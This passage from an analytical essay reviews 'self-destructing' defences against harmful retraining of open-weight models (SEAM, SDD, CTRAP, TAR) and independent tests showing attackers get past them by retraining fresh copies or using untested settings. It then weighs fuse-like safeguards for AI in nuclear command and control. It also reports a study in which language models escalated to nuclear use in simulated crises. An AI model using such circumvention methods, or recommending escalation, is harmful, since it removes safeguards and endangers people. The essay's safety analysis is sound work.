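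Wang and colleagues count a protected model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its ability stays above 30. They report that no attack in their main tests on Llama 2 7B achieved this, but their tables include two newer models that meet both conditions. Llama 3.1 8B reached a harmfulness of 12.6 with an ability of 35.5, and Llama 3.2 3B reached 17.5 with 40.4. Llama 2 7B also reached a harmfulness of 11.7, with its ability almost intact, when the harmful examples came from topics that the developers had not used to set the trap.

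All three figures are far below those for the unprotected models, and some of the apparent failures may be classifier errors, since the classifier can label an agreeable opening as a harmful answer. Still, in each case the safeguard failed by the developers' own threshold before the model became useless. Protection also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's ability score from 61.5 to 55.2 before any attack.

The second method, SDD (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), is simpler. It trains models to respond to harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions. Asked how to bully a child online, for example, a model might respond with a biography of J.K. Rowling. Harmful retraining has to make these answers less likely, and Chen and colleagues argue that because the answers are good, the model unlearns how to write good answers in general. They measured ability with two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and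 OpenBookQA.

| Protected model and test | Before | After harmless retraining | After harmful retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.8 | 45.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, OpenBookQA | 31.8 | 32.6 | 13.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, MMLU | 47.0 | 49.1 | 29.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 35.0 | 13.8 |

The comparison does not include an unprotected model after the same harmful retraining, so it does not show how much of the loss is due to SDD. The harmfulness tests do include one. After retraining on up to 100 harmful examples, the unprotected chat model gave answers with the highest possible harm rating to as many as 80 percent of requests, and the protected one gave none. Answers with lower ratings could still be harmful, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The protected version of Llama 2 without chat training did less well, giving answers with the highest harm rating to 15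 to 21 percent of requests.

CTRAP, the third method, simulates a single step of harmful retraining while the developer is still preparing the model. It then adjusts the weights so that, after such a step, the model would answer everything with one fixed word, "error". Yi and colleagues tested it by retraining models on 100 to 500 harmful examples, with 20 passes through them. On Gemma 2 9B, the unprotected model's rate of harmful answers rose from 7 to 66 percent as the number of examples grew. The protected model's rate stayed below 3 percent up to 300 examples, then rose to 7 and then 11 percent. After harmless retraining, the average accuracy of three protected models was within a point of the unprotected models' average on each of three tasks.

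Yi and colleagues measured how often the model gave harmful answers and how accurately it did harmless tasks. Neither measure shows directly that harmful retraining destroyed the model's ability, though they do quote a retrained model that answers with a long string of "error". The rise in harmful output at 400 and 500 examples is a warning sign, because if each harmful training step damaged the model further, harmful output should fall as training goes on. CTRAP is also sensitive to the size of the simulated step. With 100 harmful examples, the best step size gave 2.2 percent harmful answers, while one half as large gave 8.4 percent and one five times as large gave 10.8 percent.

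### Independent tests

Researchers with no stake in these methods have found them much weaker than their developers did. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) examined fifteen protections against harmful retraining and tested six of them, including SDD and CTRAP but not SEAM, on four models. In all 72 runs, the protected model ended up more harmful than it had been at release. In some of the harshest runs, the protected models ended up almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

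One method, which works as a barrier, kept harmfulness low on one model throughout. In several runs, the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, which is at least part of what a self-destructing model should do. In most runs, though, protection only delayed the harm.

Zloczower and colleagues explain this by the order in which the two sides act. The developer acts once, before release, and has to design the protection around limited assumptions about the attacker, such as a single simulated step in CTRAP. The attacker acts second and controls every later change to the weights, so they can attack in ways the protection's fault model doesn't cover.

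TAR has had a similar history. According to Zloczower and colleagues, Qi and others re-tested it and overturned conclusions from its original evaluation by changing routine details of the retraining. Chen and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, found that the share of a TAR-protected chat model's answers with the highest harm rating rose from 3 percent to between 33 and 60 percent.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added protections. To make the test fair, it used protected weights released by the methods' developers, including TAR's. Every model had at least one weakness through which it became highly harmful while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. The paper also cites a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of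 harmful retraining, while independent testers had confirmed several hundred at most.

The developers' published statements answer some of this criticism. Henderson and colleagues aimed only to make misuse harder, expected attackers to overcome some protections, and warned against over-confidence. Chen and colleagues call SDD an imperfect complement to other safeguards. Wang and colleagues report that a different kind of change to the weights defeated SEAM in 98 or 99 percent of attempts, about as often as it defeated the unprotected model. Some additional training lowered the rate for SEAM to 36 percent. They also say that attacks designed to keep a model capable need more study.

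Developers could also simulate stronger attacks during training, as in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Zloczower and colleagues doubt that a developer can win by training for longer, since the attacker decides how much effort to put in after seeing the result. Delaying attackers would still help if most of them give up early, but nobody has measured how many do.

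### How far this resembles a weak link

Engineers use fuses and shear pins to guarantee that one part fails before another. They rely on five conditions: both parts are under the same stress, their failure thresholds are known, the gap between the thresholds is wider than the variation in them, the failure is permanent, and nothing can bypass the failed part. Self-destructing models come closest to meeting the first condition, shared stress. The same training updates act on the same weights, so they expose the model's abilities and safeguards together, provided the updates resemble the harmful examples the developer used.

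But this choice of stress excludes most accidents, because these methods are designed to stay dormant during harmless retraining that can weaken refusals by mistake. The model would therefore keep working in the case most like a weapon caught in a fire. SEAM's refusal training may help a little here. After training on harmless requests that sounded sensitive, a protected model still refused 98 percent of unsafe prompts, compared with 90 percent for an unprotected one.

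Thresholds are much harder to find. For Llama 2 7B, ability fell below 30 between four and five times the lowest learning rate, but this figure holds for one model, one set of examples and one number of steps. In another test, Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into harmless data until a fifth of the total was harmful. Ability did not fall, and harmfulness rose to 9.5, just inside their limit of 10.

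The margin is equally uncertain. Wang and colleagues ran each setting 20 times and got similar results, which suggests that the trap works consistently when an attacker does what its developers expected. Even if none of the 20 runs failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent. An attacker also won't choose settings at random.

The comparison with a weapon does not hold for permanent failure, although the damage to a single copy of a model does seem to last. Wang and colleagues retrained a ruined model on 10,000 examples, using about 50 times the computation of the original attack, and its ability score rose only from 24.5 to 25.8. They conclude that a full repair might cost as much as training a new model.

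An attacker doesn't need to repair the ruined model, however, because they can start again within minutes from the file they originally downloaded. A melted capacitor disables the only weapon present, whereas an attacker can make as many copies of a model as they like. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that the trap will fail at least once. If it failed in one attempt in a hundred, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 300 would have a 95 percent chance of getting past it at least once.

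The problem is smaller when the developer keeps the weights. CTRAP is intended for commercial services, where customers upload examples and the company retrains the model on its own computers. An attacker ends up with access to a ruined model and never holds an intact one. The company will have other copies, but it can refuse to run a second attempt. The protection then depends on the company's control of its computers as much as on the weights. Similarly, erasing a key from a sealed device works only if nobody outside the device has a backup.

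Henderson and colleagues point out that malicious users can also avoid the trap by switching to an equally capable model without protection, if one is available. An earlier, unprotected release of the same model would also work. Protection inside the weights therefore matters most for a model that is clearly better than any already available.

### What a guarantee would require

An average over test runs says little about the worst case, and the worst case is what an attacker looks for. A guarantee would have to begin with a stated set $A$ of changes that someone might make to the weights. For a change $a$, let $H(a)$ be the harmfulness of the resulting model and $U(a)$ its usefulness to the attacker. The developer would then have to show that

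$$H(a)\le h\quad\text{or}\quad U(a)\le u\qquad\text{for every } a\in A,$$

where $h$ and $u$ are the agreed limits. A benchmark checks this for a few dozen members of $A$, and a single exception among the rest is enough to break the guarantee.

The choice of $U$ also matters. Developers measure general knowledge and reasoning, but an attacker may want only one skill, such as writing fraudulent emails. A model could do badly on a test of law and chemistry and still write those emails well. The guarantee would need to cover the abilities that make the harmful task possible, which are harder to list.

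Existing proofs do not show that a model will become useless before its safeguards give way. Chen and colleagues prove that harmful retraining lowers general ability under some settings of a simplified model, which shows that self-destruction is possible but not that it must happen. Wang and colleagues' theorem limits the error in a shortcut they use to calculate SEAM's training steps, but it does not limit what an attacker can do.

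Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, state that no existing method of resisting retraining has a theoretical guarantee. They devised a method that provably slows retraining when nobody is trying to defeat it. They also proved that for a broad class of such methods, including theirs, an attacker who knows enough can restore the original speed with only a linear increase in model size. Methods that do something other than slow retraining might escape this result. Self-destruction is a candidate, but SEAM also relies partly on slowing the attacker, and nobody has shown whether the result applies to it. Erasing harmful knowledge does not prove that a model resists retraining either (*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

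No guarantee could cover every possible change, because an attacker with enough data and computing power can overwrite all the weights and train a new model. The most a developer could promise is the goal that Henderson and colleagues set in 2022, which is that the released model gives an attacker no advantage over starting from scratch. For an attacker with $n$ examples of the harmful task, they write this as

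$$\max_{f}M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f}M\big(f(\theta^{r},D_n)\big)\le 0,$$

where $\theta$ is the released model, $\theta^r$ a model with random weights, $D_n$ the examples, $f$ a way of retraining and $M$ the resulting skill at the harmful task. BERT-tiny came close to meeting this for one task, within the 50 attempts that the researchers allowed. For a large language model the first maximum would have to cover every method of retraining within the attacker's means, including those that nobody has yet invented.

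## Where could a weak link go if AI is used in nuclear command and control?

A weak link protects a warhead from stray energy in an accident. It can't stop a launch that a leader orders because of a false report, since the weapon then receives the correct signals and works as designed. Preventing that mistake is a job for *nuclear command, control and communications*, or NC3, the network of sensors, computers, radio links and people that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders to the forces.

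Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, divide nuclear command and control into three functions: assessing the situation, working out possible responses, and directing the forces. When they wrote, the American network had more than 200 separate systems and was over 30 years old. In an attack by intercontinental missiles, a leader has about 15 minutes to decide.

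### AI in the network so far

There is little public evidence about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and most of it is American. In the 2026 War on the Rocks interview *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" as the Pentagon adopts AI. They mention some progress in NC3 cyber defence, but say most of the effort goes into planning, intelligence analysis, other military operations and office work.

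The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* is more worrying. Drawing on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, it reports that AI is entering "left of launch" systems, which try to predict a nuclear launch and identify what an attacker could disable to prevent it.

Other uses are still proposals. Hruby and Miller discuss software to combine satellite and radar data faster than people can, and software to reroute messages around damaged links. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) proposes using language models to help the Pentagon understand how a crisis might escalate. Peters thinks reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two military educators whom Hruby and Miller quote, argued in 2019 for an AI system that would detect an attack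 and direct a response leaders had chosen in advance. Hruby and Miller consider automated retaliation the riskiest use.

### Promises of human control

In its 2022 defence strategy, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for every decision to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them, according to Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, which relays an analysis by Erin Dumbacher for *Foreign Affairs*. The Nuclear Posture Review, which the Pentagon issued with the strategy, also covers actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. The same year, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint document on human control during a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

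When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, China joined the United States in affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. The statement covers only the decision itself, so a president who personally ordered a launch because an AI system falsely reported an attack would have complied with it. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials who worked on nuclear policy treat the agreement as only a starting point.

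Russia's position is less formal. Petr Topychkanov, a Russian researcher whom Hruby and Miller quote, says that automation in Soviet and Russian nuclear systems has never replaced the human in the loop. He is describing a practice, which a government can change without breaking a promise. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a weak source, reports that in December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems in Resolution 80/23, and that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution. Such resolutions do not bind governments.

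A broader agreement seemed possible in November 2026. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that China, Russia and the United States were negotiating over AI in the nuclear sphere. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* says the talks concerned rules against automated decisions on nuclear use. Russia was wary because formal limits could restrict its military freedom.

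When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Neither this Reuters report nor the summaries in Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* and Diyalog Gazetesi's *Tarihi karar* mentions a clause on AI. The Lima sentence therefore still appears to be the furthest-reaching statement that Washington and Beijing have made together on AI in nuclear command.

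### When silence is dangerous

A warhead that cannot detonate is in a safe state, whatever else is happening. NC3 as a whole has no such state. If part of the network stops communicating, its government may suspect an attack, and Hruby and Miller note that American and Russian doctrine both allow a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the fear that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. A weak link that tripped by mistake could cause the same confusion.

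What "inoperable" means, and whether it is safe, depends on the function.

| Function | What "inoperable" would mean | Safe state | Who bears the cost of a false trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting warning data | The AI gives no assessment | Analysts go on working from the satellite and radar data | The government that loses warning time, and any country it then attacks by mistake |
| Advising decision-makers | The model gives no options or forecasts | Silence, if the staff can do the work themselves | The leaders and their staff |
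| Passing on orders | Messages do not arrive | None that suits every order | Potentially every country in the crisis |

For warning data, the safe state is a slower system that still works. American satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, ground radars check the missile's path, and analysts in Colorado confirm both before they alert the leadership. If AI software that combined the two kinds of data failed permanently, the analysts could still compare them as they do now. Their screens would have to make the failure obvious, because analysts could otherwise mistake a blank display for a sign that no missiles were in flight. But Hruby and Miller expect larger sensor networks to produce more data than people can process in time. If the AI failed in such a network, analysts might not be able to warn the leadership in time.

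The effect also depends on which part fails. In Russia, an automatic warning goes to the leadership, and a duty officer reports it over a separate channel and, if necessary, argues that it should go no further. If the officer's channel failed, the warning would still get through, but without the officer's objection.

A weak link that shuts down an AI model is easiest to accept where the model only gives advice. Hruby and Miller cite a RAND study which concluded that ordinary programs and simulations can quickly give leaders options without AI. If the weak link tripped by mistake, leaders would lose a useful tool, perhaps in the middle of a crisis, but they could still see the warning data and send orders unless the staff had come to depend on the model.

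A weak link in the system that passes on orders brings back the always/never problem, since a link that blocks a false order to launch also blocks a genuine order to stand down. In Russia, losing communication can even make a launch more likely. A system called Perimeter, which the Soviet Union deployed in 1986, was designed to pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker if sensors detect nuclear explosions on home soil and contact with the leadership is lost, unless someone deactivates it in time. Anthony Barrett, a risk researcher whom Hruby and Miller cite, suggests that Perimeter could mistake a meteorite strike for a nuclear attack, or could launch if terrorists cut its communication lines.

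Permanent failure makes more sense in the weapon, at the far end of the chain. Weaver explains that a strong link that receives a wrong signal locks permanently in the safe state. A mistaken lock disables one weapon, leaves the network working and gives no other country a reason for alarm.

A similar safeguard could work after launch. Former senator Sam Nunn has proposed that nuclear states develop the ability to destroy their own missiles if they launch them by mistake, as operators can with satellite launches. The destruction would be permanent, but the safeguard would be active, because someone would have to notice the mistake and send the command. An enemy who learned the command could also use it to stop a real retaliation.

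### Illustration: an adviser behind a fuse

Suppose a command post runs an advisory language model on a rack of processors (the set-up and its numbers are invented). The model's text can leave the rack only through one transmitter, which draws its power through a fuse bolted to the same metal plate as the processors. In normal use, the plate stays below 70 °C. The fuse melts at 90 °C, before the processors start making errors at 110 °C. It also melts if the current rises well above normal. The staff then receive nothing more from the model until an engineer has inspected the rack and fitted a new fuse.

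The fuse has to melt before the processors make their first errors, not just before they stop, because a damaged model can keep writing fluently after its reasoning has gone wrong. If the fuse stays 15 degrees cooler than the processors during a fire, it melts when they reach 105 °C, five degrees below the point where their errors begin. If someone mounts it further away and it stays 25 degrees cooler, it melts when they reach 115 °C, which is five degrees too late. In a rack that warms by five degrees a minute, the staff would receive a minute of output from a faulty machine.

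| Event | Does the fuse stop the output in time? |
|---|---|
| A fire or cooling failure heats the whole rack | Yes, if the fuse and the processors warm together |
| A lasting surge reaches the shared power supply | Yes, if the fuse opens before the processors make errors |
| A very brief spike reaches the power supply | Probably not, because the fuse takes time to melt |
| The supply voltage drops too low | No |
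| Radiation flips a bit in a stored weight | No |
| An intruder alters the weights or the incoming data | No |
| A sound machine gives a wrong answer | No |

The protection in the first two rows would be worth having because it works without software and without anyone noticing the fault. But it requires the transmitter to be the only way out of the system. A second network port would defeat it, as would an officer reading the maintenance screen to someone over the telephone.

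The last row matters most. Suppose the processors are at 60 °C on a steady power supply, and the model wrongly classifies a missile test as the start of an attack, with 99 percent confidence. That calculation uses the same circuits and about the same amount of power as one that gives the right answer. Temperature, voltage and current don't distinguish the two, so the designer has no threshold to set.

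False alarms of this kind can happen without damaged hardware. In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. A fuse that protects against heat and surges would not have stopped the report.

Recent models can also recommend dangerous actions when nothing is wrong with their hardware. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* describes a King's College London study in which three language models played opposing sides in nuclear crises. According to the article's detailed figures, 95 percent of games involved nuclear "signalling", which includes threats, although its opening describes this as the share in which the models launched strikes. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games and GPT-5.2 in 79 percent. GPT-5.2 went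 on to all-out nuclear war in 14 percent, and Claude never did.

No model chose to surrender or de-escalate in any game. GPT-5.2 seemed fairly restrained until the researchers set a deadline, then escalated sharply. That is a poor sign for advice that leaders would need within minutes. An intact weak link would have let all of the models' decisions through. The models were playing against one another, so the study is little evidence of what officers would do with advice from a model.

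A designer could add software that blows the fuse when an answer looks wrong. The protection would then depend on the software recognising a wrong answer, and would no longer be passive. A person could cut the power instead, but Hruby and Miller warn that people may not spot an AI system's error, or reach their own conclusion, in the time available. They also describe *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated result even when it contradicts one's own expert judgement.

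### The case for borrowing from warheads

Weaver argues that designers could build more fail-safe features into command and control without making legitimate messages harder to send. At a 2012 workshop he cites, participants were far more worried about command and control, cost and security than about the safety of American warheads. Hruby and Miller want research on "fail-safe protocols" for AI in high-consequence uses. Their paper does not propose a weak link for AI, although Hruby directed Sandia, the laboratory that invented the weak link, from 2015 to 2017.

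The other warhead principles are easier to apply to AI. Engineers can isolate an AI system by keeping it off the networks that carry launch orders. Pravda.Ru lists proposals for one-way data links with a human operator, backed by analogue fuses and mechanical two-key locks. Designers can apply incompatibility by requiring a code for any launch order and storing that code out of the AI system's reach.

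AI could also weaken the protection that independent sensors give against false alarms. Satellites and radars detect missiles in different ways, so a single fault is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. If each independently gives a false alarm on one occasion in a thousand, both will do so on one occasion in a million. But if one model interprets both sets of data and wrongly reports an attack on one occasion in 10,000, false alarms from the combined system are a hundred times more likely.

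*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, a War on the Rocks article, draws on the regulation of civil nuclear power. It proposes estimating the likelihood of an accidental launch for each combination of AI and other systems, and keeping it below an agreed limit. This would be a better test than asking whether a human is present. It would also raise again Walske's problem of deciding what the probability refers to, such as a single assessment or a year of operation. A model that assesses the sky every ten seconds makes about 3.2 million assessments a year, so one false alarm per million assessments would mean about three a year.

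The estimate would be hard to support. Hruby and Miller point out that early-warning systems have had few real failures to learn from, so engineers would have to simulate most of the data. They also wrote in 2021 that adequate methods for testing such AI systems did not yet exist.

### The case that the comparison misleads

Adversaries would like parts of a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system to fail. A component that heat or a power surge can easily destroy gives them a target they could disable just before an attack.

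A weak link is meant to fail permanently, which can also be a drawback in a communications network that should recover as quickly as possible. Hruby and Miller favour AI that restores communications by finding new routes, because a government that can manage the damage may feel less pressure to escalate.

Treating the human in the loop as a kind of strong link is also risky, because a false report can persuade a person to send the correct signal. Dumbacher therefore argues that people should keep control of early warning as well as the final decision, at least until engineers have solved problems such as AI systems' tendency to invent facts. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also makes meaningful human control one of its five principles. It attributes some of the risks to machine learning itself, and engineers cannot remove those risks by adding a physical weak link.

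These objections are convincing for warning systems and shared communications, where a permanent failure could cause the crisis it was meant to prevent. They are weaker for locks inside individual weapons and for an advisory model that the staff can do without. A fuse on the advisory model's hardware would be cheap and might be worth fitting, although overheated processors are probably a much smaller danger than wrong answers from processors that work properly. The staff would also have to practise making decisions without the model, or losing it would soon become unsafe.
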